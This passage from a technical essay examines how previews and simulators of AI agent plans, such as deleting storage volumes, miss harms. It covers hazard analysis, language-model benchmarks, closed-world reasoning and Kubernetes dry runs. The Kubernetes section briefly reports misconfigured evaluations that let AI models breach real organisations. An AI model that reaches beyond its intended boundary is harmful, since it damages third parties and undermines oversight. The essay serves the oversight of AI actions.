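Tracing works from existing records, so it can miss harms that depend on timing or on part of the plan going wrong. Engineers have structured methods for these. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, as a systematic examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. The team combines each step of the process with a fixed set of guide words, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. Applied to "delete the 120 volumes", some of the guide words suggest these problems:

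- No: the provider refuses to delete a locked volume, so the saving is smaller than predicted.
- More: the deletion also removes backups tied to a volume, much as Grigorev's database took its snapshots with it.
- Part of: the agent stops halfway, and nobody is sure which volumes are left.
- Early: the deletion happens before someone has read data that they need.
- Other than: a server attaches one of the volumes between the preview and the deletion, so the agent tries to delete a disk in use.

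The HAZOP guide word "early" could lead the team to the audit, but systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) fits this case better. HAZOP looks for departures from what the designer intended, and the storage plan does its damage when everything goes as intended. In STPA, an analyst starts with the losses that the company can't accept, such as being unable to produce its records, and draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For each control action, the analyst considers whether harm could come from not taking it, taking it, taking it at the wrong time, stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

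Deleting a volume is harmful if someone still needs its contents. The analyst then works out why a controller might delete it anyway. In this case, both the agent and the reviewer can see whether a server has the volume attached now, but neither can see who attached it last quarter, so the preview should include that information.

By this stage the list of omissions may be long. Nuclear engineers use a phenomena identification and ranking table to decide what their accident simulations must include. A panel of experts rates each phenomenon by its importance to a stated outcome and by how well anyone understands it. For the storage plan, with avoiding harm and saving money as the outcomes, it might look like this:

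| Omitted matter | Importance | Present knowledge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the volumes contain | high | low | investigate first |
| Jobs in other accounts that attach volumes | high | low | investigate first |
| Minimum contract terms | medium | high | add to the simulator |
| Extra entries in the activity log | low | high | leave out |

The panel ranks matters that are important but poorly understood first. Before the Castle Bravo test, the reactions of lithium-7 with very fast neutrons would have been among them if anyone had listed them. The panel comes last because it can rank only what is already on its list.

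### Searching with language models

A language model can list hazards in minutes, so it is a natural tool for this work. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how good these lists are, but they don't include the figure that matters most here.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared analyses of car hazards by nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with those by certified engineers. The benchmark has 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The cases differ in speed, weather, road layout, other traffic and similar conditions. Each model first described the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. Another language model, whose scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings on a sample, then graded these descriptions against the certified engineers'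 versions.

With worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for the chain of events and its fit with the situation was 0.20. Wu and colleagues trace major failures to omitted context: the models described a plausible accident but left out the circumstance that made the situation dangerous. This resembles the false-safe futures in SafeWebWorld, except that here the task was to find the danger.

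The models did poorly at judging how serious a hazard was. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability, and a lookup table turns the three ratings into a risk class. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that counts every class equally. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them much more likely to put cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. This error rose from 14.9% to 41.0% of such cases. A company might therefore let a model propose omissions but should not let it decide which ones are too minor to investigate.

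Siddique collects several earlier results. In one study, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information about hazards. In another, between 19% and 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that four models wrote were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. All three figures measure how much of the output was good. To estimate how many hazards a search missed, a reviewer needs to know what share of the experts' hazards the model found and how many real hazards it found that the experts hadn't. *SAFARI* doesn't provide these numbers either, because the malfunction was given in advance.

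A model's own coverage statistics are poor evidence that its list of hazards is complete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an automated STPA that identified 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions, with every hazard linked to at least one action and every action linked to a safety constraint. The paper calls this chain "closed by construction" because a program creates a slot for every combination and derives a constraint from each. A hazard the model never thought of has no slot, so its absence doesn't lower the coverage statistics. The paper also found that thoroughness varied more than threefold when models from five vendors ran a standard STPA, so one model's list gives little idea of how long a complete list would be.

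False suggestions are less of a problem here than in a final safety analysis. An engineer may spend ten minutes checking a dependant that doesn't exist, but the company loses its records if the audit job is missed. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, recommends requiring a qualified engineer to accept or reject everything a model produces, with the reasons recorded. It seems right to treat a model's list of omitted variables the same way.

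### Estimating how much two searches missed

Comparing two searches can also give an estimate of how many effects both missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose two teams separately search for effects that the simulator omits. Team A finds 12, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16.

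Team B found 6 of team A's 12 effects, which is half. If B's chance of finding an effect doesn't depend on whether A found it, B should have found about half of all the effects. B found 10, so there should be about 20 in all. In general, if the teams find a and b effects with m in common, the estimate is

N = ab / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

About four effects would then remain unknown. This estimate is very rough because the lists are so short. If the teams had shared five effects instead of six, the estimate would be 24 effects in total, with seven unknown. If they had shared seven, it would be about 17 in total, with two unknown. The estimate also depends on how the teams' entries are matched, since two differently worded entries may describe the same effect.

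The larger difficulty is that some effects are easier than others for both teams to find. Suppose there are 40 omitted effects, of which 10 are obvious and 30 are obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious effect and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each finds 8 + 3 = 11. They share 6.4 obvious effects and 0.3 obscure ones, or 6.7 in all. The formula gives 121 / 6.7, or about 18, although the true number is 40. The estimate is too low because both teams found most of the obvious effects, which increased the overlap between their lists, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate.

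Shared blind spots often have an identifiable cause. If neither team can see the audit account, neither will find what happens there. If both learn from incident reports, both will miss what the reports leave out. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses a voluntary database of aviation reports and cautions that it favours hazards that occurred, that someone noticed and that people survived. Giving both teams the same language model, or showing one team the other's list before it searches, has the same effect on the estimate.

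The formula can also overestimate the total if the teams find few of the same effects because one searches only technical records and the other only contracts. But teams usually have similar training and access, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. An estimate well above the number of known effects is a good reason to keep searching, while one close to that number is only weak evidence that the search is nearly finished. Finding 16 of 20 effects also doesn't make the coverage q equal to 0.8, because some effects are much more likely than others to lead to harm.

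### Planting known harms

An engineer can also plant harms and check whether the preview shows them. For example, the engineer could copy the storage plan, attach one of the 120 volumes to a server that a service needs, and run the preview. If the preview still reports that no service is affected, something is broken. If the engineer plants 20 such harms and the preview shows 19, the detection rate d is probably near 0.95. Even 20 out of 20 wouldn't prove that the preview catches every such harm, because a simulator that catches only 86% of them has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 20.

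The tester needs to confirm that each planted harm occurred in the simulation. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, built this check into tests of robot control programs. Their software plants faults in a digital twin of a robot, for example by making one arm let go of an object before the other is ready, swapping the roles of two objects in the instruction, or delaying an arm's commands. It then checks the run's record for evidence that the fault took effect. The researchers tried all 74 permissible combinations of task, control program and fault, and obtained valid evidence for 63. Without the check, a tester might have counted some of the other 11 as faults that the robot handled well.

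Their work also supports planting harms that don't stop the plan from succeeding. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but the software detected a safety violation. A preview that showed only whether the task was complete would have shown no problem in any of these runs. A tester of the storage simulator should therefore also plant harms that don't change the predicted saving.

Seeded tests estimate d much better than q. To plant a harm in a simulation, the tester has to express it in the simulator's state variables, so the simulator must already represent the harm's route. For example, a tester can't plant the loss of audit records in a simulator that stores nothing about what volumes contain. A tester could instead put a dummy job in a separate account and run the preview. It would be useful to learn that the preview doesn't report the job, but only someone who had already thought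 of jobs in separate accounts would run this test.

To estimate q, the company needs a list of harms compiled without reference to the simulator, such as a list of its own past incidents. If the simulator stores the route to harm in 14 of 20 past incidents, q may be around 0.7 for incidents of that kind. This list has the same bias as the aviation reports, because it omits harms that nobody traced to their cause.

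### What to do with a variable once someone has found it

Adding an omitted variable to the simulator is often the best way to handle it, but it isn't the only way, and for some variables the data needed to add them don't exist.

Suppose the company suspects that someone needs a few of the 120 volumes but doesn't know how many. Let k be the number needed, and suppose reconstructing each one's contents would cost $5,000. The plan saves $1,200 a month, or $14,400 in the first year, so its net saving that year is 14,400 − 5,000k dollars. The table compares five ways of treating k.

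| Treatment | Value of k | First-year result in the preview | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it fixed | 0 | $14,400 | none at first, but the assumption is easy to forget |
| Add it to the simulator | 3, from the attachment log | −$600 | collecting the data and keeping it current |
| Vary it over a range | 0 to 10 | −$35,600 to $14,400 | someone must justify the range |
| Let it take any value | 0 to 120 | −$585,600 to $14,400 | the result may be too wide to use |
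| Add a discrepancy term | not modelled | $12,400, give or take $3,000 | needs a record of past errors |

The original simulator in effect held k at zero. This is acceptable if the preview states the assumption and someone has reason to believe it. Most omitted variables have to stay fixed, since no simulator can include everything.

Adding the variable gives the most informative preview, but each addition needs data and maintenance. If the new part comes from another team's model, its assumptions have to come with it. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, stress that information about uncertainty should not get lost when one model's output feeds another. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, point out that in some fields small additions interact in such complicated ways that more detail can make a model less accurate.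 This risk is small for an added fact such as "three volumes were attached last quarter", but much larger for a new sub-model that predicts how auditors will react to missing records.

Varying k over a range avoids having to know its value, but someone has to choose the limits, and people tend to choose them too narrow. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. When seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed, each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. Varying also works better for numbers than for missing mechanisms. A number can be raised or lowered, but Thompson and Smith note that it is not at all clear how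 to assign probabilities to the different equations a model might have used.

Letting k take any value from 0 to 120 requires no judgement about likely values. The discrepancy term instead uses past experience, correcting the forecast by the average error of earlier forecasts and adding the spread of those errors. The figures in the table assume that earlier clean-ups came out $2,000 worse than forecast on average, with a typical spread of $3,000. This method takes little work once the records exist, but it corrects only for measured errors, so it would miss losses that nobody traced to a clean-up.

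### When a bound is too wide

A bound is too wide if the decision could go either way within it. The storage plan breaks even at k = 2.88, so on cost alone it is worth doing if the company needs two of the volumes or fewer. A range of 0 to 2 would be narrow enough to approve the plan, and so would a range of 3 to 10 to reject it, even though it is much wider. A range of 0 to 10 would leave the decision open. Narrowing it to 0 to 5 would take effort and not change that, so an engineer should look specifically for evidence on whether the company needs at least three.

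Even the widest treatment can help a reviewer compare plans. Suppose that, before deleting the volumes, the agent copies them all to archive storage, where each costs $2 a month to keep and $20 to restore. The first-year saving is then 120 × $8 × 12 = $11,520 if nobody needs any of them, and $9,120 if the company has to restore all 120. The value of k is as uncertain as before, but it now has little effect on the saving. If every available plan has the same enormous range, however, the reviewer learns only that the variable is important.

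Imprecise probability lies between a bare range and a single probability. The modeller gives a set of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out, then reports the lowest and highest expected results across the set. For example, the storage team may be confident only that the chance of someone needing a given volume is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected number of needed volumes is then between 0.12 and 6, and the expected first-year result is between −$15,600 and $13,800. Under a cautious rule, the plan must at least break even on average for every distribution in the set, so the company could approve it only after establishing that the chance is at most 2.4%. A single guess of 1% would have given an expected result of $8,400, without showing that the plan would lose money on average at some of the other probabilities the team hadn't ruled out.

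The idea also appears in proposals for AI systems with formal safety guarantees. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which an AI system comes with a world model, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Dalrymple designed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, along similar lines. The programme's plans included models that can express imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probability distributions. A proof in such a model has to hold for every distribution in the set, so it doesn't depend on a modeller picking the right one. But the set covers only uncertainty that somebody has written into the model. If no distribution in it includes the audit job, the records can disappear even though the proof is valid.

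### The chance of a big surprise

Even after this work, the simulation may omit something important. Thompson and Smith propose that the forecast include a probability of this. They use "model-land" for the hypothetical world in which a simulation is perfect and its frequencies are real probabilities. A "Big Surprise" occurs when something the simulation cannot mimic turns out to matter. It invalidates the model's probabilities, because the conditions under which they held no longer apply. Nobody can describe such an event within model-land, so its probability has to come from outside.

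Thompson and Smith describe two ways to estimate how likely a model is to fail badly. For "weather-like" tasks, in which people make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon see the outcome, a record of past forecasts shows how often the model fails badly. For "climate-like" tasks, with few forecasts or a long wait, experts have to judge how the model relates to reality. Their example is an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate models produced a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the average global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged the real chance to be only about two in three. That adjustment was larger than much of the uncertainty the modellers had calculated.

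When an AI plans a storage clean-up, its prediction about the bill can be checked against the monthly invoice, but its prediction about lost records can't be checked until much later. The preview might therefore read: "We expect to save $1,200 a month. We think there is a one in ten chance that something outside the model will matter more than this saving."

The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and the evidence on experts' ranges is a reason to distrust it. But leaving it out is also a judgement because, as Thompson and Smith argue, presenting a model's output at face value amounts to an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect. If the preview includes a rough figure, a reviewer can also ask where it came from and what would lower it.

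They have also built an automatic warning into some of their forecasting systems, a "purple light" that comes on when the simulation enters conditions it has never covered or produces abnormal output. The light means that nobody should interpret the forecast in the usual way. The storage company could use a similar warning for plans of an unusual size or type. But the light depends on what the model represents, and in the storage preview every server, service and price would have looked normal.

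## Showing that part of a model is complete

It is often possible to show that a simulator includes everything of one kind in one place, though no one can show that it includes everything in the world that matters. If every booking for a hotel has to go through its booking system, and the system has no booking for room 12 tonight, then nobody has booked room 12. But the lack of any record of noise in that system does not show that the guests next door will be quiet.

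Every completeness claim is limited to a particular kind of effect. People can check the claim if all effects of that kind must pass through a point where a person or mechanism can block or record them. The world as a whole has no such point, and "anything that might go wrong" is not a kind of effect that a mechanism could detect.

### Four grounds for a completeness claim

From strongest to weakest, the usual grounds are:

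1. Enforced limits: a mechanism makes other effects of that kind impossible, as when a cloud provider rejects every request from an account without permission. The claim is false only if the mechanism is faulty or misconfigured, or if there is a way around it.
2. Exhaustive records: every event of that kind leaves an entry, so a missing entry means that the event did not happen. The claim is false if some events bypass the record or if somebody has deleted entries.
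3. Declarations: whoever is responsible for a component states that it has no other effects. The claim is false if that person is mistaken or if the component has changed since.
4. Expert judgement: someone who knows the system can think of no other effects. The claim is false whenever there is an effect that the expert didn't think of.

An access rule blocks unexpected users as well as expected ones, and a complete log records both. A declaration or judgement covers only what the person making it considered, and harms are usually missing from a model because nobody considered them. The mechanics were experts judging a fault tree from their own trade, and they still failed to notice most of what was missing from it.

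The order is only a starting point, because a log read this morning may be better evidence than an access rule set up three years ago and never tested. Many claims also depend on several grounds at once. If a rule blocks every account on a list, and the list came from a colleague's memory, the claim that nobody else has access is no stronger than that memory.

### How a directory listing closes part of a world

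*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) defined a type of statement that marks which parts of a planner's information are complete. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) had already used such statements in XII, a planner that issues commands to a Unix computer.

The planner XII starts with incomplete information, so it can't treat every missing fact as false. But some commands return everything of a certain kind. For example, "ls -a" lists all the files in a directory. If XII runs it on /tex and gets back paper.tex and proofs.tex, it can conclude that /tex contains no other files. Golden and colleagues stress that XII learns this from an action it has carried out, so it isn't making a closed-world assumption.

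XII can't store this conclusion as a list of negative facts, since there are infinitely many file names that are not in /tex. It uses two databases instead. One holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The other holds statements about where the first is complete, written LCW(Φ) for "local closed world". LCW(Φ) means that, however one fills in the variables in Φ, if the resulting fact is true in the world, it is in the fact database. After the listing, XII adds two facts and one statement:

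LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

This means that the fact database lists every file f whose parent directory is /tex. To determine whether notes.txt is in /tex, XII first looks for that fact. If the fact is missing, XII checks whether a completeness statement covers it. One does, so the answer is "false". For the directory /papers, the answer is "unknown", because no statement covers it.

Small details of the command determine what the listing covers. Without "-a", it omits hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, so the conclusion no longer follows. Even with "-a", the listing doesn't show the contents of subdirectories.

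Later actions can cancel a completeness statement. Suppose XII has complete information about which files are in /tex and how long each one is.

| Later action | Effect on XII's information |
|---|---|
| Compress a file in /tex | XII no longer has every length, because compression changes the file's length to an unknown value |
| Move a new file into /tex | XII may lack the new file's length, so the statement about lengths no longer holds |
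| Move a file out of /tex | the statement still holds for the files that remain |
| Delete every file in /tex | XII has complete information about the contents, whatever it had before |

Golden and colleagues call the problem in the first row information loss and the one in the second domain growth. XII checks for both during planning. If a step would cancel a statement that a later step needs, XII can move the step, measure the new file to restore the statement, or show that the statement never covered the file. For example, moving a text file into /tex does not affect a statement about the PostScript files there.

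These rules cover changes that XII registers. Golden and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the files undetected, or at least that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. In case this assumption failed, their working program attached expiry times to its facts and completeness statements.

Completeness statements also greatly reduced XII's work. On 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable, XII examined 420 plans and executed 55 steps with the statements, compared with 3,707 plans and 724 steps without them. Without them, it also failed to finish eight of the problems within the time limit because it kept running commands to look for a file that wasn't there. Unlike Fodor's robot, which never knows when to stop thinking, XII can stop looking for a file once it has listed every directory where the file could be.

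Later researchers extended the method. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) presents an inference procedure that covers the earlier one and is "sound and complete". "Complete" here means that the procedure finds every conclusion that follows from its starting statements, whether or not those statements are true. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) allows a completeness statement to name possible exceptions. A reviewer who reads "nobody uses this disk, except possibly the audit team" knows whom to ask.

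### Completeness statements in databases

Database researchers use much the same idea. They compare the actual table with an ideal one that contains every true row. With a completeness statement, they assert that every row of the ideal table that meets a certain condition is also in the actual table. A query's answer is complete if the query returns the same result on both tables.

Suppose a company has a table of volume attachments, with a statement that it includes every attachment made from the main account. Three queries then have answers of different quality:

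- "Which volumes did the main account attach in March?" has a complete answer, because the statement covers every row that matters.
- "Which volumes did any account attach in March?" has an answer that may be too short. Every volume in it belongs there, but volumes attached from other accounts may be missing.
- "Which volumes did no account attach in March?" has an answer that may be too long. A volume attached only from another account will be in it wrongly.

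An agent looking for unused volumes makes the last kind of query. Each row missing from the attachment table adds a volume to the deletion list, so a less complete table makes the proposed saving look larger.

If a query combines tables, the statements have to cover the relevant part of each. To list the volumes attached by jobs that the finance department owns, the company needs complete records of both attachments and job ownership.

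### Deriving that a program changes nothing else

XII's statements concern what is in a record. In program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, researchers can also prove that a program changes nothing outside a certain area of memory.

John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 for programs that work with shared memory. In this logic, the notation

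{P} C {Q}

means that if the memory described by P is as P says when program C starts, C will run without touching any other existing memory, and Q will be true if it finishes. The frame rule, named after the frame problem, then allows this step:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The expression P ∗ R means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. So if R was true of its part before C ran, it is still true afterwards, provided that C also does not assign a new value to any program variable that R mentions.

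The parts must not overlap. Suppose x and y both hold 1, and C writes 2 into memory cell x. If x and y are two names for the same cell, y now holds 2 as well. An ordinary "and" between the two starting facts allows this possibility, but ∗ rules it out because one cell can't be in both parts, so y still holds 1.

The step is valid because {P} C {Q} could not have been proved if C wrote outside its own memory. R can describe one cell or a million without anyone having to list them, so this one rule replaces thousands of frame axioms. The conclusion that the rest is unchanged follows from the proof, rather than being assumed by default as it is with inertia.

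The rule also handles properties like "backed up" correctly. Suppose a program is about to erase a region of memory that holds the only backup of some data. Whether the data are backed up depends partly on that region, so this property can't be part of R, and the rule doesn't allow anyone to conclude that the data are still backed up. An inventory that stores "backed up: yes" as a separate label would wrongly carry the label forward.

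Many verification tools achieve something similar with "modifies" clauses. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method's modifies clause lists the existing objects that the method may change. The verifier checks every line of the method, including its calls to other methods, against the list. If the method writes to a log that is not on the list, verification fails. Once the method passes, other parts of the program can rely on it to leave every unlisted existing object unchanged.

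If an author leaves an object that the code modifies out of a modifies clause, the verifier reports an error. This is a considerable improvement on successor state axioms, where a forgotten effect goes unnoticed. But the verifier can't check the clause for an external library whose code it can't inspect, so there the clause is only the author's declaration.

Even a correct proof covers only the kinds of effect that its logic can describe. A program that never writes outside its own memory can still occupy the processor and delay other programs, or run down a battery. In 2014 researchers showed that, on many memory chips then in use, accessing one row of cells often enough could flip bits in neighbouring rows, so physical memory doesn't always keep its parts as separate as the logic assumes. A proof about memory also can't cover how people react. For example, a finance manager who sees a lower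 storage bill may cut next year's storage budget.

For AI plans, the most important omissions are the actions a program requests from other systems. A short script can send a cloud provider 120 requests to delete disks while writing only to its own memory. A proof that the script changes nothing else in the computer's memory would be correct, but it would not cover the 120 disks the provider erases.

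### A dry run that fails when it might have side effects

Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines, has a dry-run mode that depends on several of these grounds. Kubernetes guarantees in its documentation for version 1.36 that a dry run will not be saved to storage or have any other side effects. When someone submits a change as a dry run, the server checks permissions, fills in default values, merges the change with what is already there and validates the result, as usual. It then returns the object it would have saved, without saving it.

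However, companies can add extensions, called admission webhooks, which the server contacts while processing a request. An extension that checks whether a new application meets the company's rules might also write to an outside system, and the server can't undo that write. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that each extension must therefore declare either that it has no side effects or that it suppresses them during a dry run. If a dry run would trigger an extension that has declared neither, it fails without the server contacting the extension. Red Hat notes in its reference pages that extensions registered through an older version of the interface may still have their side effects marked as "Some" or "Unknown".

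Kubernetes handles a missing declaration well. It requires a positive statement that a preview will have no side effects, so a gap in the record stops the preview and somebody notices. A system that applied the closed-world assumption to the list of known side effects would run the preview whenever the list was empty.

But the server checks only the declaration. If an extension declares that it has no side effects but sends an email each time the server contacts it, a dry run will send the email. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry run, called for developers to check every built-in admission controller and change those with side effects. One of these subtracts each request from a quota, so without a change, a dry run would have used up the quota. The promise of "no side effects" therefore rests on a limit in the server's own code for the saving step, the developers'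 inspection for built-in components, and declarations for everything else.

The promise also covers only the dry run, but a reviewer needs to know what the real run will do. Much of what Kubernetes does happens after it has saved a change. When someone deletes an object in a real run, the server first records the time of the deletion. Outside programs may then start clean-up work, in any order, and one of them might delete a cloud disk. A dry run saves nothing, so it never triggers this work and its response can't show the results. Some of the values it returns, such as random names, network addresses and any field that an extension fills in, will probably differ in the real run.

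Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so a company that relies on these permissions alone can't let an agent preview deletions without also letting it carry them out.

Enforced limits can also fail, because their configuration may not do what the person who set it up believes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations had let its AI models breach three real organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anyone who relied on the intended boundary of those evaluations was wrong about what the models could reach.

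### Whether language models respect a declared boundary

A true completeness claim is useful only if the reader of the record applies it, and that reader may now be a language model. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 short scenarios. Each scenario gives facts, rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. It appears once under each of the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, with the same facts, which makes 960 instances. The prompt specifies which assumption applies and which kinds of fact are complete.

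The right answer is the same under all three assumptions in 128 of the scenarios and depends on the assumption in the other 192. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%. On the 192 scenarios alone, with a scenario counted as correct only if a model got all three versions right, accuracy ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%.

The last two columns of the table cover missing facts under the local closed-world assumption. The right answer is "false" if the record is complete for that kind of fact and "unknown" if it isn't.

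| Model | All instances | The 192 scenarios | Missing fact, record complete | Missing fact, record incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

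The overall scores make the weaker models look better than they are. Llama 4 Scout scored barely higher than the 70% that a program would get by ignoring the stated assumption and always answering "unknown" for a missing fact. Such a program would be right on every scenario where the assumption makes no difference and on half of the remaining instances.

Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never treated an incomplete record as complete here, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the record complete. When the researchers asked for a decision instead of an answer, these three models requested more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where they should have refused. For a reviewer of AI plans, this excess caution is usually less harmful than treating an incomplete record as complete.

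But this caution was not reliable. A further test gave the models two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one incomplete. In the main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash had been right about every fact missing from an incomplete record. In the further test, it treated facts missing from the incomplete source as false in about 30% of cases. In the storage example, the same mistake would be to search one account's inventory, find no user of a volume, and conclude that no account uses it.

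The models also made mistakes when the scope of a claim changed. In one set of dialogues, the researchers declared every kind of fact complete and then withdrew the declaration for some kinds, but not for the kind being asked about, so the answer should have stayed "false". Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in a third of these dialogues, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 97%.

Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the instructions were clear and the task is not too hard for a language model. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates and tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results provide little evidence about how the strongest current agents would handle real records. The prompts also included the completeness claims, and no model had to judge whether to believe them.

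There is little reason to leave this step to a language model. Belardinelli and colleagues computed the right answers with a short program that applies the rules to the known facts, looks for an explicit denial, and then applies the closure rule to whatever is still missing. A preview tool could do the same and use a language model only to turn people's questions into queries.

### "No other system uses these volumes"

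Suppose the storage agent supports its plan with the sentence "no other system uses these volumes". Nobody can check this as written, because "system" might mean anything in the main account or anything in the company, "uses" might mean attaching a volume or needing the data on it, and the sentence has no dates. Each ground supports a different, narrower claim.

| Ground | Evidence | What it supports | When the claim lapses |
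|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | an access policy that lets only the main account attach the volumes | no other account can attach them | when someone changes the policy |
| Exhaustive record | the provider's log of all attachments over the past year | nobody attached them in that year | at the next attachment |
| Declaration | each team's written reply that it doesn't use them | the teams that replied know of no use | on a date set in advance, or when a team's work changes |
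| Expert judgement | an engineer's view that unattached volumes are leftovers | most such volumes are unused | on a date set in advance |

The company starts with the access policy and finds that the audit account has permission to attach the volumes, so no enforced limit supports the agent's sentence. Permission doesn't prove use, but it gives the company a reason to check the log for that account. The log contains entries for the audit job attaching the same three volumes once in each of four quarters. The agent's sentence is false for those three volumes and well supported for the other 117.

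Declarations alone might have missed the audit, because the replies are complete only if the list of teams asked is complete. If the company asked only the teams with servers in the main account, all of them could truthfully have replied that they didn't use the volumes.

The engineer's judgement is right about 117 of the 120 volumes, or 97.5%, so it is an excellent rule of thumb for a single volume but a poor basis for a claim about all of them. If each volume independently had a 97.5% chance of being unused, the chance that all 120 were unused would be about 5%.

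The log can't show which data the company has to keep for legal reasons, so that needs a separate check with its lawyers. The log also covers only the past, so a new attachment before the deletion would make the claim false, just as a new file in XII's directory can.

An expiry time reduces this risk, but the company can reduce it further by combining the log with a block on new attachments to the 117 volumes. It can start the block, read the log, and keep the block in place until the deletion. The log then covers everything up to the block, which prevents new attachments after that. (Keeping the block for a whole quarter before deleting anything would amount to a pilot.) If a block isn't practical, the company can make the deletion depend on a last-minute check. Kubernetes offers something like this for updates. A client can send the version number of the object it last read, and the server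 rejects the update if the object has changed since. The company's check would have to cover the volume's attachment history as well as the volume itself.

The agent could then replace its sentence with: "The provider's log records every attachment from any account, and it shows none for these 117 volumes in the past twelve months. We blocked new attachments at 09:00 today, before reading the log, and this claim no longer holds if anyone lifts the block. The claim also does not cover data that the company must keep but nobody attaches."

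## Testing completeness against real execution

A company can test a completeness claim by carrying out part of a plan and watching what happens, but according to a well-known argument, such tests can never show that a model is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry that officials wanted to use to judge proposed nuclear waste sites, but they thought the same was probably true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

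In a closed system, nothing outside the stated conditions can affect the result. Their example of an open system is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home because the person's mother has died. The statement was sincere, but it did not account for such an event.

A simulator's forecast can match the real result even when the simulator is wrong, because two of its errors can cancel, so it is easy to trust a match too much. Suppose a company deletes 100 volumes that cost $10 a month each. Twenty are still within a minimum contract term, so the company keeps paying for them and saves $800 a month. A simulator that uses an outdated price of $8 and ignores contract terms also forecasts $800. Its forecast will be too low when the company deletes only volumes without contracts.

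Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the common practice of fitting a model to half of the data and testing it against the other half. The model usually matches the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the second half becomes part of the fitting. A company does much the same if it adds a rule to its simulator after every incident and then announces that the simulator reproduces all past incidents.

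### Testing for a stated use

Researchers disagree about whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and some held that models can only be invalidated. Engineers often answer that a model only needs to be good enough for a particular use, not true. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that people routinely use Newtonian mechanics, which is, strictly speaking, false, and get valid predictions wherever its errors don't significantly affect the answer. They therefore assess whether a particular prediction is valid, rather than whether the model is valid in general.

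Oreskes and colleagues had already considered a version of this answer. Some modellers of nuclear waste sites had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case showing compliance with federal regulations. That assumes the regulations are adequate. Another researcher had suggested relaxing a performance standard if uncertain data made it impossible to meet, as long as the new standard was still acceptable, and Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable.

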